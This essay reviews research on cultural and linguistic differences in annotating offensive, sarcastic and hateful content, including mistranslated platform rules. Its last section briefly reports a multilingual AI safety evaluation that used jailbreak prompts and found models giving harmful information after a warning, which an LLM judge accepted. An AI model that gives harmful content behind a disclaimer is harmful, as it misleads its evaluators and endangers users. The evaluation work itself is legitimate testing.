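Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences on a much larger scale in *D3CODE*. They recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped the countries into eight regions, and had each person rate 40 English comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". The full set had 4,554 comments, half of them chosen because earlier raters had tended to disagree about them.

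The team reported the regional averages in a companion paper, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024). With the lowest point on the scale counted as 0, ratings averaged 1.19 in the Arab countries, 1.13 in Latin America, and 0.80 in both Oceania and the region made up of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, but the largest gap, 0.39 points, is only about a third of the usual spread of ratings within a region. Half the raters received a short definition of extremely offensive language, which narrowed the regional differences but did not remove them.

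The regions also didn't divide neatly into Western and non-Western. One comment mockingly urged Trump supporters to defend a "child predator Christian". Majorities in Latin America, Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian region found it offensive, while majorities in North America, Western Europe, the Arab countries and East Asia did not.

Davani and colleagues suspected that moral values explained some of the regional gap in ratings, so they had raters complete a questionnaire on six moral concerns after the rating task. Care is concern about physical and emotional harm to others, and purity is concern about bodily and spiritual contamination. Raters who scored higher on either tended to find comments more offensive, and scores differed between regions. The team then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between region and ratings is explained by a third factor.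 Care and purity each accounted for a statistically significant part of the gap, and care accounted for more than purity, though most of the gap may have other causes.

Davani and colleagues also split each person's care score into the country's average and that person's distance from it. Someone who scores 4.5 in a country that averages 4 has a country part of 4 and a personal part of 0.5. Each extra point in the personal part went with ratings 0.14 points higher, a clear effect. They take this as evidence that individual values matter more than national ones. That seems too strong, because the estimate for the country part was larger, at 0.27, although it was not significant (p = 0.087), which is unsurprising with only 21 countries.

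Part of the link between moral scores and offensiveness ratings may only reflect how people use scales, since a rater who strongly agrees with most moral statements may also give most comments high scores. D3CODE had no anchor posts to correct for this. Such a habit would not explain the results in East Asia, where higher care scores went with lower offensiveness ratings. D3CODE attributes this reversal to its unusual Chinese sample.

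### Country against individual

D3CODE itself provides the strongest evidence against a large country effect. In Davani and colleagues' statistical model, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, differences between countries for 2.9%, and differences between regions for 0.7%. Chance-corrected agreement was also similar within and across regions, at 0.09 to 0.14 among raters from the same region and 0.09 to 0.11 between raters from different regions.

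*Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual* (2018) collected 18,125 toxicity ratings of the same set of comments from crowd workers in 50 countries. The differences between countries were highly significant, but those between individuals were larger.

A difference between countries can be statistically clear and still explain little of the disagreement between raters. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 50% in another would call a post hateful. With 1,000 raters in each, the gap is more than four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet two people from the first country will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and one person from each country will disagree 50% of the time. Country explains only about 1% of the variance, so knowing where someone lives barely helps to predict their answer.

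Other demographic facts do not help much more. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues trained a language model to predict individual people's ratings on five tasks, including offensiveness and politeness. Adding a rater's age, gender, race and education to the input improved predictions for people whose ratings were already in the training data. Most of that gain came from people with a rare combination of attributes, which effectively identified them as individuals. For new people, the predictions were hardly better than those made from the text alone. Country was not among the attributes, so the result applies to nationality only by analogy. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, also warns against predicting a person's labels from those of their group.

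Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, tested how stable D3CODE's patterns are by randomly splitting its raters into two halves and fitting the same model to each, using a method that pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero. Concern about care was the only rater characteristic that predicted ratings by itself in both halves. Being from Egypt or China predicted ratings in both halves only in combination with another factor, such as age or social status. Only about half of the effects the model found appeared in both halves, which is a good reason to distrust fine-grained claims about how people from a particular country rate.

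Most of these figures concern how strict raters are on average, so they don't show that nationality is nearly irrelevant or that a company could hire anyone with good English. The 2.9% in D3CODE describes how far apart the countries' average ratings lie. Suppose five of ten posts contain a slur known only in Australia, and the other five contain one known only in South Africa. If raters in each country flag the five they recognise, both countries have the same average. A model of average strictness would then attribute nothing to country, even though the two disagree about every post.

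In Multi3Hate, the Indian panel rated 60% of the memes as hateful and the American panel 51%. If the Indian panel had simply been stricter, the two would have disagreed on 9% of the memes, but they disagreed on 33%. These figures imply that about 21% of the memes were hateful only to the Indian panel and 12% only to the American one. A general difference in strictness explains little of this disagreement. Chance explains a good part of it, since even mixed panels disagreed on 21% of memes.

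The same distinction may explain why two analyses of CREHate seem to conflict. Lee and colleagues found significant differences between most pairs of countries. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), a re-analysis of several datasets, found that adding raters' cultural zone to a model reduced the unexplained variance between raters by about 5% on average, but did not significantly improve the model for CREHate. The re-analysis tested whether people from one zone rate higher or lower in general, and CREHate's national panels could be about equally strict while objecting to different posts.

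Maurer and colleagues' results also suggest that ratings depend on the match between rater and text. About 40% of the effects in their D3CODE models combined a characteristic of the rater with a feature of the wording. Women, for instance, seemed to rate comments with slurs about prostitution as more offensive. Nationality is therefore a poor predictor of how strict someone will be, though it may still be a good way to tell whether they will recognise a particular insult.

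### Differences without an answer key

None of these experiments shows that any rater was wrong, because the labels do not distinguish misreadings from differences in norms. Davani and colleagues say that they do not treat any group's labels as more correct than another's. To count errors, researchers need an answer key, such as the author's account of what a text meant.

The experiments do not isolate nationality either, so the effects of platform, age or experience could be mistaken for cultural differences. Lee and colleagues recruited Australians, Britons and South Africans through Prolific, Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Singaporeans through Tictag, and these platforms attract different workers. Only 3% of the American raters were in their twenties, compared with 73% of the South Africans. The Americans also all had Mechanical Turk's "Masters" status, which means they were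 highly experienced.

The instructions may have added to the effect. CREHate instructed its raters to label posts from their "cultural perspectives" and to think about how people of their nationality would see them. A rater who does this reports what she believes her compatriots think, which may differ from her own view and may exaggerate what is typical of the country.

A national panel may also include hardly anyone from the group under attack. About 68% of CREHate's Australian raters were white and 24% were Asian. Aboriginal Australians, whom the published categories do not list separately, can have made up only a small share of the panel that judged "abbo". The raters knew Australian English, but most did not belong to the community that the word insults.

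Multi3Hate avoids differences between platforms because Bui and colleagues recruited everyone through Prolific, but the language changes with every country. D3CODE kept both the platform and the language constant. Its weakness is that raters only had to describe their own English as highly proficient.

Raters could also choose "I do not understand this message". Those in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6% of the time, and those in sub-Saharan Africa and East Asia about 2%. It is unlikely that people in Vietnam found English comments easier to follow than people in Canada did. Raters in the regions with the lower rate may have been less willing to admit confusion, or less likely to notice that they had missed something. Davani and colleagues removed these answers before comparing regions, but ratings from people who misread a comment without realising it stayed in the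 data and count as cultural differences.

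## Experiments that check outside raters against insiders and authors

Some experiments check outside raters' labels against either a first-party label, which the text's author gives, or the labels of people who share the author's background. The comparisons between countries had no such reference. Most of these experiments use sarcasm or irony, because whether the writer intended it is a matter of fact. Sarcasm was also a common source of disagreement in CREHate.

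Insiders' labels are a weaker standard for scoring outsiders than authors' own labels, because insiders misread each other too. *BESSTIE* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of Google reviews and Reddit comments in three varieties of English. One native speaker of each variety labelled the texts for sarcasm, and a second relabelled 50 of them. The two speakers' kappa was 0.47 for Australian English, 0.51 for Indian and 0.63 for British. An outsider whose kappa with the first Australian was 0.5 would therefore agree with them about as well as the second Australian did.

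### Indian annotators and American sarcasm

Joshi, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2016), in *How Do Cultural Differences Impact the Quality of Sarcasm Annotation?*, gave two Indian linguists 2,278 tweets and 5,854 forum posts that American annotators had already labelled. Both women were over 50 and had more than 8,000 hours of experience annotating English, so any trouble they had was unlikely to come from poor English. They knew American life mainly through international news.

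| Kappa between | Tweets | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| American annotators | 0.81 | not reported |
| The two Indian annotators | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| First Indian annotator and American labels | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Second Indian annotator and American labels | 0.51 | 0.29 |

The two Indian annotators agreed with each other more than either did with the Americans. Shared misreadings could explain this, but the two are also linguists of similar age and training, who might judge sarcasm similarly for that reason. A study with only two outsiders can't show which explanation is right. The American labels for the forum posts are also less reliable, because they came from crowd workers identified by US internet addresses, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that some may have been elsewhere.

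On the tweets, the Indian annotators mostly erred by seeing sarcasm where the Americans saw none. They labeled 22% and 20% of the non-sarcastic tweets sarcastic, and missed 15% and 21% of the sarcastic ones. Since most tweets were not sarcastic, each annotator made at least three times as many false alarms as misses. They had become suspicious of every sentence. On the forum posts, they missed far more of the sarcasm, 33% and 59%, perhaps because it was often a short passage in a long post.

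The annotators could manage unfamiliar words by looking up slang in Urban Dictionary and, after meeting a term a few times, going back to check their earlier labels. Unfamiliar people and situations caused more trouble. The annotators had to search for the story of Terri Schiavo, a woman at the centre of an American dispute over the right to die, before they could judge a post about her. They missed the sarcasm in "Love going to work and being sent home after two hours" because they did not think of the long commute or the possibility that the writer had lost the job. In much of India a sunny day is not an obvious reason to wish you were outside, and the annotators labelled as sincere a tweet tagged "#yay" about having to work while the sun was out.

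Americans could have had some of these difficulties too. One of the hard tweets was about the forwards at West Ham, an English football club, whom many Americans would not have known.

Joshi and colleagues then trained classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the American labels. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random sarcastic text above a random non-sarcastic one, where 0.5 is chance. Training on Indian labels instead of American ones lowered AUC from 0.82 to 0.77 for tweets and from 0.73 to 0.67 for forum posts. Neither drop was statistically significant (p = 0.22 and 0.48), and they concluded that the annotators' difficulties did no significant harm.

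That conclusion is more reassuring than the results justify. Every measure fell in both datasets, and accuracy on the tweets dropped from 80.5% to 74.1%, or about 145 more tweets wrong. The paper doesn't explain how it calculated significance. If the test compared only the five rounds of training and testing, it could have detected only a large effect. The classifiers also used only single words, so they could hardly have learned who Terri Schiavo was from anyone's labels. Bad labels might reduce a more capable model's accuracy further.

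The researchers also tried to predict which texts the Indian and American annotators would disagree on, so that a project could send just those to insiders. Their predictor was right for 67% of tweets and 76% of forum posts. But the annotators agreed on about 80% of tweets and 87% of forum posts, so always predicting "agree" would have been right more often.

### Authors' labels across Arabic dialects

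*The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation* (Abu Farha and Magdy, 2022) had a better answer key, because the people who wrote its 1,400 Arabic sentences had stated the dialect and whether they meant the sentence sarcastically. Twenty-two native Arabic speakers then labelled the sentences for both, with five labels for each sentence.

Many annotators could not tell when they were reading a foreign dialect. The Egyptians recognised 88% of Egyptian sentences, but they also labelled as Egyptian more than half of the sentences in each other category, including Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and books. They recognised only 6% of Levantine sentences and 3% of Maghrebi ones. Levantine speakers recognised 29% of the sentences in their own dialect and more often took them for Gulf Arabic. Written dialects share many words, and some of their differences can only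 be heard.

To score the sarcasm labels, the researchers used F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of a rater's "sarcastic" labels that were right, with recall $R$, the share of sarcastic sentences that the rater caught:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A perfect rater scores 1. The score also depends on how common sarcasm is, so the last row below gives the F1 of a rater who calls everything sarcastic.

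| Annotators | Egyptian text | Levantine text | Gulf text | Maghrebi text | Standard Arabic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian (11) | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Levantine (6) | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Gulf (1) | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Maghrebi (4) | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| "Sarcastic" every time | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

Abu Farha and Magdy conclude that annotators tend to do better on their own dialect, and recommend hiring native speakers. The table supports this only in part. Egyptian and Levantine annotators had no advantage on text in their own dialects. The Egyptians did struggle with Gulf and Maghrebi sentences, and on the Maghrebi ones they scored slightly below what a rater would get by calling every sentence sarcastic. But the set contained only 10 sarcastic Gulf sentences and 21 sarcastic Maghrebi ones, and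 there was only one Gulf annotator.

Exposure to a dialect probably matters more than being a native speaker of it. Of the 22 annotators, 21 said they knew Egyptian Arabic, seven Gulf Arabic and five Maghrebi. Everyone did fairly well on Egyptian text, but Egyptians did less well on some of the dialects they seldom hear. A company that assigns Egyptian posts to a Levantine moderator may lose little accuracy. Assigning Levantine posts to an Egyptian moderator is riskier, particularly if she doesn't notice that a post is in another dialect.

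Asking annotators which dialects they know is an unreliable way to choose them. The Levantine speakers who labelled Maghrebi sentences all said they did not know the dialect, but they scored as high as native speakers. Maghrebi speakers who claimed to know Levantine Arabic scored lower on it (0.29) than those who didn't (0.41). On Gulf text, however, Maghrebi speakers who claimed to know the dialect scored higher (0.46) than those who didn't (0.17).

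### Errors that native speakers make too

A follow-up, *Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!* (Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues, 2022), used the same Arabic sentences and 1,400 English texts whose authors had also labelled them. Five native speakers of the text's language judged each one, but they were not necessarily from the author's country or region.

| | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic texts that the majority missed | 39 of 200 | 50 of 200 |
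| Other texts that the majority called sarcastic | 164 of 1,200 | 101 of 1,200 |
| F1 of the majority vote | 0.613 | 0.665 |
| F1 of individual labels | 0.523 | 0.525 |

Half of the English texts and 40% of the Arabic texts that the majority called sarcastic were not meant that way. Joshi's Indian annotators made the same kind of mistake, so a high rate of false alarms does not show that a rater is foreign. People told to look for sarcasm seem to find too much of it. The writers' labels for their own texts also contain errors. One writer complained of losing a follower after mentioning an illness, added "Dontcha love Twitter", and labelled the text as not sarcastic.

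Abu Farha and colleagues attributed 36% of the missed English sarcasm to a lack of context about the speaker and 33% to a lack of world knowledge. "Biden is a great President like none other we have had" could be sincere or sarcastic, depending on the writer's politics. In Arabic, 52% of the misses involved world knowledge, 26% idioms and 20% proverbs. Human raters also missed 8 of the 21 sarcastic texts that used words specific to one dialect.

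Outside raters can also miss content. Bhandari describes a 2021 study by Kim and colleagues that compared how outside raters and the people who wrote the posts labelled cyberbullying. The outsiders labelled fewer posts as bullying and were less likely to notice implicit references to it. A sarcasm rater may suspect any cheerful sentence, but an outsider has little reason to suspect an implicit reference to bullying.

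### How large the insider advantage is

The sarcasm studies are too small to give a general figure for insiders' advantage. Psychologists have measured this advantage more often for emotions, usually by asking people to name the emotion in a photographed face or a recorded voice. Elfenbein and Ambady (2002) combined 97 such studies in *On the Universality and Cultural Specificity of Emotion Recognition*. People everywhere did better than chance, and they were about nine percentage points more accurate on average when the person expressing the emotion came from their own national, ethnic or regional group.

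The advantage was smaller between groups with more contact, such as those living in the same country. Majority groups were also worse at recognizing minorities' emotions than minorities were at recognizing theirs. The Arabic results fit both patterns if Egyptian is treated as the majority. The nine-point advantage should not be applied to moderation, because a frightened face looks much the same across cultures, but people who have never seen a new slur won't understand it. Insiders may have almost no advantage on most posts but a nearly total one on a few.

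### Irony in five varieties of English

In *EPIC*, Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues collected 3,000 pairs of a social media post and a reply, 600 each from Australia, Britain, India, Ireland and the United States. Seventy-four raters from the same countries judged whether the replies were ironic. Each rater received texts from all five countries, so the design could show whether raters recognise irony better when it comes from their own country. However, the people who wrote the replies did not say what they had meant, so the ratings cannot be checked against their intent.

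Frenda and colleagues instead compared each rater's labels with the majority label. Irish raters had an average kappa of 0.50 with the majority and Indian raters 0.41, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.062). However, a majority drawn from five countries is a poor standard for judging accuracy, because it can outvote Indian raters when only they recognise the irony in an Indian reply.

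*MultiPICo* (Casola, Frenda and colleagues, 2024) extended the collection to nine languages and came closer to testing this. It used an index of polarisation that is high when people in each group agree among themselves but differ from other groups. For English, dividing raters by nationality gave an average of 0.26, barely above the 0.25 for random groups of the same sizes. Dividing them by age or ethnicity showed a clearer difference, with 0.25 against 0.21 for random groups in both cases. Nationality mattered more in French and Portuguese.

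Indian English is a possible exception. The researchers also measured how far raters of each nationality differed from everyone else on the texts that those raters considered ironic. The highest value in the English data, 0.50, was for Indian texts that Indian raters considered ironic. Indians may have caught irony that the others missed, but Indian texts also scored 0.46 when Australians considered them ironic and 0.45 when the British did, so people may just disagree about them more. None of the other four nationalities differed most from the rest on texts from their own country.

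BESSTIE adds only indirect evidence, from a language model. Srirag and colleagues trained the model on texts and labels from one variety of English and tested it on another. Its performance stayed fairly stable on sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative) but fell notably on sarcasm. Both the texts and the annotators differed between varieties, so the drop can't be attributed to the annotators alone.

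### Stereotypes at home and abroad

The correct label for a stereotype can differ between societies, because it depends on whether the belief is common there. For *SeeGULL*, Jha, Davani and colleagues (2023) used language models to generate pairs of a nationality and an attribute, such as "Italian, gangsters". Three people living in the nationality's region then said whether each pair was a commonly held stereotype, regardless of their own opinion of it. For the most distinctive pairs, the researchers also asked three people who identified with a group from the region but lived in North America.

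The two panels agreed unanimously on the stereotype that Italians are gangsters. All three raters in North America recognised the stereotype that Indians smell bad, but none of the three in the group's own region did. Two raters in the group's own region recognised the stereotypes that Japanese people are greedy and that Iranians are cruel, while nobody in North America did. A stereotype counted as common if at least two of three raters recognised it. Across the seven regions, at least 10% of the stereotypes were common only outside the region. Jha and colleagues did not compare two panels from the same region, so chance must account for some of the differences.

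Both panels could be right, since people of Indian origin in North America may have heard an insult that people in India rarely encounter. A moderator in Delhi could therefore miss an insult aimed at Indians in Toronto. The right insider to judge a post depends on where it circulates as well as on whom it describes.

### Telling raters who is speaking

The easiest remedy is to tell raters something about the author. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers to judge tweets in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. They told some workers the tweet's likely dialect and prompted others to consider the author's likely race. Both groups were less likely to call the tweets offensive than workers who received no such hint.

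The experiment shows that a hint changes labels, but without labels from the people who wrote the posts, it can't show how many of the changes were corrections. The direction of the changes is plausible, since the researchers had also found that existing datasets linked this dialect with toxicity. But a hint could equally make workers too lenient towards real abuse. A hint also doesn't explain unfamiliar words, so someone who learns that a post is Australian will still not know what "abbo" means.

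An experiment with language models suggests that knowing an author's origin does little to make up for missing knowledge. In *Nek Minit*, Singh, Srirag and Joshi (2025) gave Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, 150 sarcastic texts in Indian English and 150 in Australian English. Naming the country of origin raised the share it recognised as sarcastic from 59% to 61% for Indian English and from 70% to 72% for Australian English. People may respond differently. Every text was sarcastic, so the test could not detect false alarms.

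### Supplying context

Annotators often ask for context. Joshi's annotators could not decide about "I have the worlds best neighbors!" without knowing more, and Abu Farha and Magdy cite a 2014 experiment by Wallace and colleagues in which annotators tended to need context to judge irony. The surrounding conversation is easy to supply, but it may not be enough. EPIC's raters saw the post that each reply answered, yet on two thirds of the pairs at least one rater still disagreed with the others.

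An explanation from the author helps much more. Abu Farha and colleagues showed raters sarcastic texts beside the authors' own plain versions, for example "Wow the weather is practically tropical" beside a statement that it was freezing. The majority of raters picked the sarcastic one in 97% of English pairs and 93.5% of Arabic pairs. The task was also easier because raters knew that one of the two had to be sarcastic, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. Authors are rarely available to explain themselves, and someone who wrote an abusive post would have a reason to lie.

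That leaves looking things up, as Joshi's annotators did. Singh and colleagues tested this by letting Gemma search the web. Recognition of Indian sarcasm rose from 59% to 85%, but recognition of Australian sarcasm only from 70% to 74%. The model's errors explain the difference:

| Errors on 150 sarcastic texts | Indian, no search | Indian, with search | Australian, no search | Australian, with search |
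|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered that it needed context | 43 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Answered "not sarcastic" | 18 | 18 | 36 | 36 |

Searching removed most of the cases where the model said it lacked context, but did not change how many times it wrongly answered "not sarcastic". Human raters are likely to have the same problem, because people look up what puzzles them, and a sentence that seems sincere doesn't puzzle them. Moderators also have little time to look anything up.

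### Letting raters answer "I don't know"

An "I don't know" option also depends on annotators recognizing when they don't know. In *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English* (2024), an Indian and a British annotator guessed whether each of 150 reviews was in Australian, British or Indian English. They agreed on only 62, but both rarely chose "Cannot say". The British annotator labelled 48% of the reviews British, a milder form of the Egypt
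annotators' tendency to label other dialects as their own.

Local raters also choose "unsure" less often than their disagreements would warrant. The annotators of *GENDIS* could mark a comment "unsure" when it mentioned gender but they could not tell whether the mention was positive, negative or neutral. At least two of the three chose this for just 17 comments, while another 362 comments had no majority for any answer. Most of those 362 were Nigerian, including phrases such as "man must hustle". Each annotator was probably sure of their own reading, but one may have read the phrase as a description and another as a stereotype.

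The option is still worth having, because the rater who does use it identifies a post that someone else should see.

### Capable outsiders and biased insiders

Several outsiders did as well as insiders. The Levantine annotators matched the Maghrebi ones on Maghrebi sarcasm and slightly outscored the Egyptians on Egyptian sarcasm. Other differences between annotators can be as large as the effect of dialect. Women outscored men on all four dialects, by 0.73 to 0.60 on Maghrebi text and 0.38 to 0.27 on Gulf text. With seven women and 15 men, this gap may reflect who happened to take part, but so may the differences between dialects. Testing candidates on texts with known answers would be a better way to select annotators than relying on their origin alone.

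Insiders can also be prejudiced, and some apparent insiders are from other countries in the region. SeeGULL's regional raters came from 16 countries but judged stereotypes about people from 178, so people from elsewhere in the region must have judged most nationalities. The two raters who recognised "Japanese, greedy" lived somewhere in East or South-East Asia and may not have been Japanese. They may have known the stereotype because it is common in their own country. If so, they can report what people there say about the Japanese, but knowing the stereotype doesn't qualify them to judge a dispute between the two countries fairly.

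## Evidence on rules written in English and applied in other languages

An annotator from the same culture as a post's author may understand the post fully but still have to judge it by guidelines that suit another society. The big American platforms usually write their guidelines in English, then have them translated for users and moderators elsewhere. A hate-speech guideline typically combines a rule, a list of protected groups, a list of banned words and some examples, and each part can fail in a different way.

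### What translation does to a guideline

Rules can be mistranslated. For Internews' *Wait, Who's Timothy McVeigh?* (2023), translators reviewed Facebook's and YouTube's public policies in Amharic, Arabic, Bengali and Hindi. They found that the Arabic version of Facebook's ban on "calls" to violence referred to phone calls, so read literally, it would not cover incitement in a post.

A translator can also choose a word with the right meaning but the wrong force. The Arabic policies often translated "lawful" with a term that suggests religious law, so a reader could think the platforms were enforcing religious law. Swear words are particularly difficult. In *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media* (2025), a study by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group, the policy lead of an Indian platform said its users could swear freely in English but less freely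 with the equivalent word in Hindi.

Sometimes there is no equivalent, as with the harmful Quechua words that matched nothing in a policy translated through Spanish. *Our Content Should Be Treated Differently* (Thakur, 2026) cites a former moderator who said that in such cases she had to write a whole report explaining why the Quechua expression resembled a violation in Spanish. Moderators who have about 30 seconds for each post have a good reason not to write these reports.

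She also objected to the list's focus on single words, which the company looked for, because in her experience hate in indigenous languages takes a whole phrase. One comment that Thakur collected accused a woman of speaking nonsense "with a dog's mouth", which in Quechua means that she isn't credible. A platform could not reasonably ban the words "dog" or "mouth". This evidence comes from very few moderators, and the two accounts are not independent, because Thakur reused interviews from the project behind Elswah and colleagues' report.

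The groups that a rule protects may be those of another society. Tamil users blamed unmoderated caste abuse on American rules that did not mention caste, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Meta's public hate-speech rules have named caste for years. A Tamil journalist told CDT that platforms remove "chapri", a Hindi caste slur, when someone reports it, but never remove comparable Tamil slurs. If she is right, the rule already covers caste, and the problem is the word list or the reviewer's knowledge. Campaigners have offered companies lists of caste slurs, and an Indian group called Tattle publishes more than 600 slurs in Indian languages, but CDT could not tell whether Meta uses any of these lists.

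Finally, the examples in the rules may be foreign to the annotators. Facebook illustrated its ban on praising dangerous people with Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a government building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Several of Internews' reviewers had to ask who he was. An example is meant to show what a rule covers, so it doesn't help a reader who doesn't recognise it. Moderators told Elswah and colleagues that their training had the same problem because it used posts from the pages of American celebrities.

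Internews reviewed the policies that users see, which are shorter than the internal guidelines for moderators. The companies may have corrected the translations since 2023. Public translations still affect moderation because platforms depend on users to report posts. Facebook's Amharic version was so poor that the reviewers had to consult the English to understand it.

### Arabic posts that Facebook deleted

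In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, many Arab users complained that Facebook was deleting posts in support of Palestinians. The dispute led Meta to commission an outside review and prompted Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen to run an experiment. For *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), they asked Arab users to submit posts that Facebook had deleted and then had other Arabs judge them.

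They received 588 responses in two weeks and kept the 448 that included the full text. About 82% of these posts concerned the conflict. The largest group, 41% of the total, was about Palestinian armed and political groups and their leaders, and another 28% was about Jews or Zionism.

The researchers then condensed Facebook's standards into 24 short rules, translated them into Arabic and hired 106 annotators in Arab countries. Ten annotators judged each post, first saying whether it broke any of the rules and then whether they personally thought it should be removed. The researchers did not tell them that the posts came from Facebook or that Facebook had deleted them. The researchers also mixed in 50 posts with obvious answers and discarded the work of anyone who got more than a fifth of these wrong.

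| | Under Facebook's rules | Personal opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements against removal | 59.4% | 71.2% |
| Posts where at least 7 of 10 opposed removal | 236 (53%) | 278 (62%) |
| Posts where at least 7 of 10 favoured removal | 147 (33%) | 72 (16%) |
| Posts where all 10 opposed removal | 125 (28%) | 155 (35%) |
| Posts where all 10 favoured removal | 44 (10%) | 6 (1%) |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.52 | 0.37 |

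These figures do not mean that Facebook was wrong about 59% of the Arabic posts it deleted, because people who think a deletion was unfair are more likely to take part in the survey. The researchers advertised it on one researcher's Facebook account, and 93% of respondents called Facebook "highly biased". Suppose, with invented numbers, that Facebook deletes 10,000 posts and is wrong about 500 of them. If the people who wrote those 500 are 20 times as likely as the others to respond, about half the posts in the sample will be wrongful deletions, even though the true error rate is 5%.

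Self-selection is less of a problem for comparisons within the sample. Annotators found a violation in 40.6% of judgements but wanted removal in only 28.8%, so they would have kept the post in at least 29% of the cases where they found a violation. This is unusually clear evidence of a difference in norms, because the same person applied the rule and disagreed with the result. The share depends on which posts people submitted.

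The ten annotators disagreed with Facebook mostly about posts supporting Palestinians and Palestinian armed groups. None of them would have removed a prayer for Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas. But they did not simply side with Arab users, as they tended to find violations in posts that attacked Jews, atheists or other groups, and all ten wanted to remove one that called Indians the dirtiest people in the world.

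The rule given to annotators in that case banned praise for people "engaged in terrorist activity" but did not name anyone. Facebook's own policy refers to the US government's list of foreign terrorist organisations, which includes Hamas. An annotator who does not regard Yassin as a terrorist could therefore follow the Arabic wording of the rule faithfully and reach the opposite result from Facebook. Much of the disagreement may be about who counts as a terrorist, and annotators who had the list might have found many more violations.

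Magdy and colleagues also had no non-Arab annotators, as they acknowledge, so they cannot tell whether Arabs read the rules differently from other people or whether Facebook applies them in a way that would surprise people of any background. They do not know whether a person or software deleted each post. The study's firmest result is that, for 125 posts, ten out of ten careful readers of Arabic found no violation of the version of the rules they had.

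### Translating the post instead of the rule

A platform can avoid translating its guidelines by translating the posts into English. In *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, Lien and Vishwanath tested whether people judge a translated post the same way as the original. They took four Mandarin posts from a leaked Facebook document, along with the English translations Facebook had obtained from Google Translate. They showed the originals to people in Taiwan and the translations to people in the United States, and asked both groups whether each post broke rules such as those on hate speech and violence.

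| Researchers' translation | Google's translation | Who objected more often |
|---|---|---|
| "You go die" | "Monkey" | Taiwanese |
| "Devious woman" | "Thief" | Taiwanese |
| "Zhentou, they are hooligans when taking clothes off!" | "When you don't have clothes, you're basically a thug" | Taiwanese (not significant) |
| "Dead Chung's fans" | "Die loyal fans" | Americans |

Translation removed the threat from the first post and seems to have added one to the last. The last post's Mandarin wording is also a common expression for die-hard fans, so the Americans may have objected to a word that the translation made more violent.

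Four posts are too few to estimate how often translation changes a judgement. The design also can't separate the effect of translation from that of culture, because Taiwanese and American respondents might have disagreed even if the translation had been perfect. Adding a group of Americans who read the researchers' own translation would have separated the two.

Machine translation probably does worst with the newest slang, where moderators most need help. In *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025), Kenyan researchers said that Google Translate favoured an outdated form of Sheng, a mixture of Swahili and English, over its modern variants. Quechua specialists complained that technology companies relied on old Bible translations and colonial-era texts.

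Nobody appears to have properly tested whether the language of the instructions itself changes ratings. A simple experiment would be to give bilingual raters the same Swahili posts and randomly assign half the raters English guidelines and the other half a Swahili translation. There is reason to expect some effect, since bilingual people sometimes answer survey questions differently depending on the language of the questionnaire.

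### A joint test in ten languages

Government AI institutes ran into several of these problems when they tried to apply one set of safety criteria across languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (February 2025) announced a joint exercise led by Singapore, Japan and Britain. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

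The institutes prepared more than 6,000 new translations of test prompts and gave them to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). A third model acted as an LLM judge and labelled each answer acceptable or not. Human annotators at the institutes then labelled the same answers, using a guide that Singapore had written for all the institutes.

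The judge and the humans disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In English, Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili, they disagreed on 5% or less. A shortage of training text can't explain this order, because Japanese has far more of it than Kiswahili. In the most common type of disagreement, the model opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer. One prompt was about running a DNA test on a named man's hair. The judge accepted the answer as factual and cautious, but the human annotator thought it encouraged the test.

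Most languages had few annotators and little cross-checking, so some of these disagreements may be human mistakes. The institutes also had to add a "not applicable" label to their guide during the work, for answers that fitted neither category. They never fully settled whether a detailed factual account of a crime counts as helping someone commit it.

Two of the English categories fitted other languages badly. The exercise defined a refusal as an answer in which the model explicitly declines. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a direct no, which would be impolite, and in Cantonese they sometimes just steered the user towards something harmless. An annotator who follows the definition strictly will count too few refusals in these languages.

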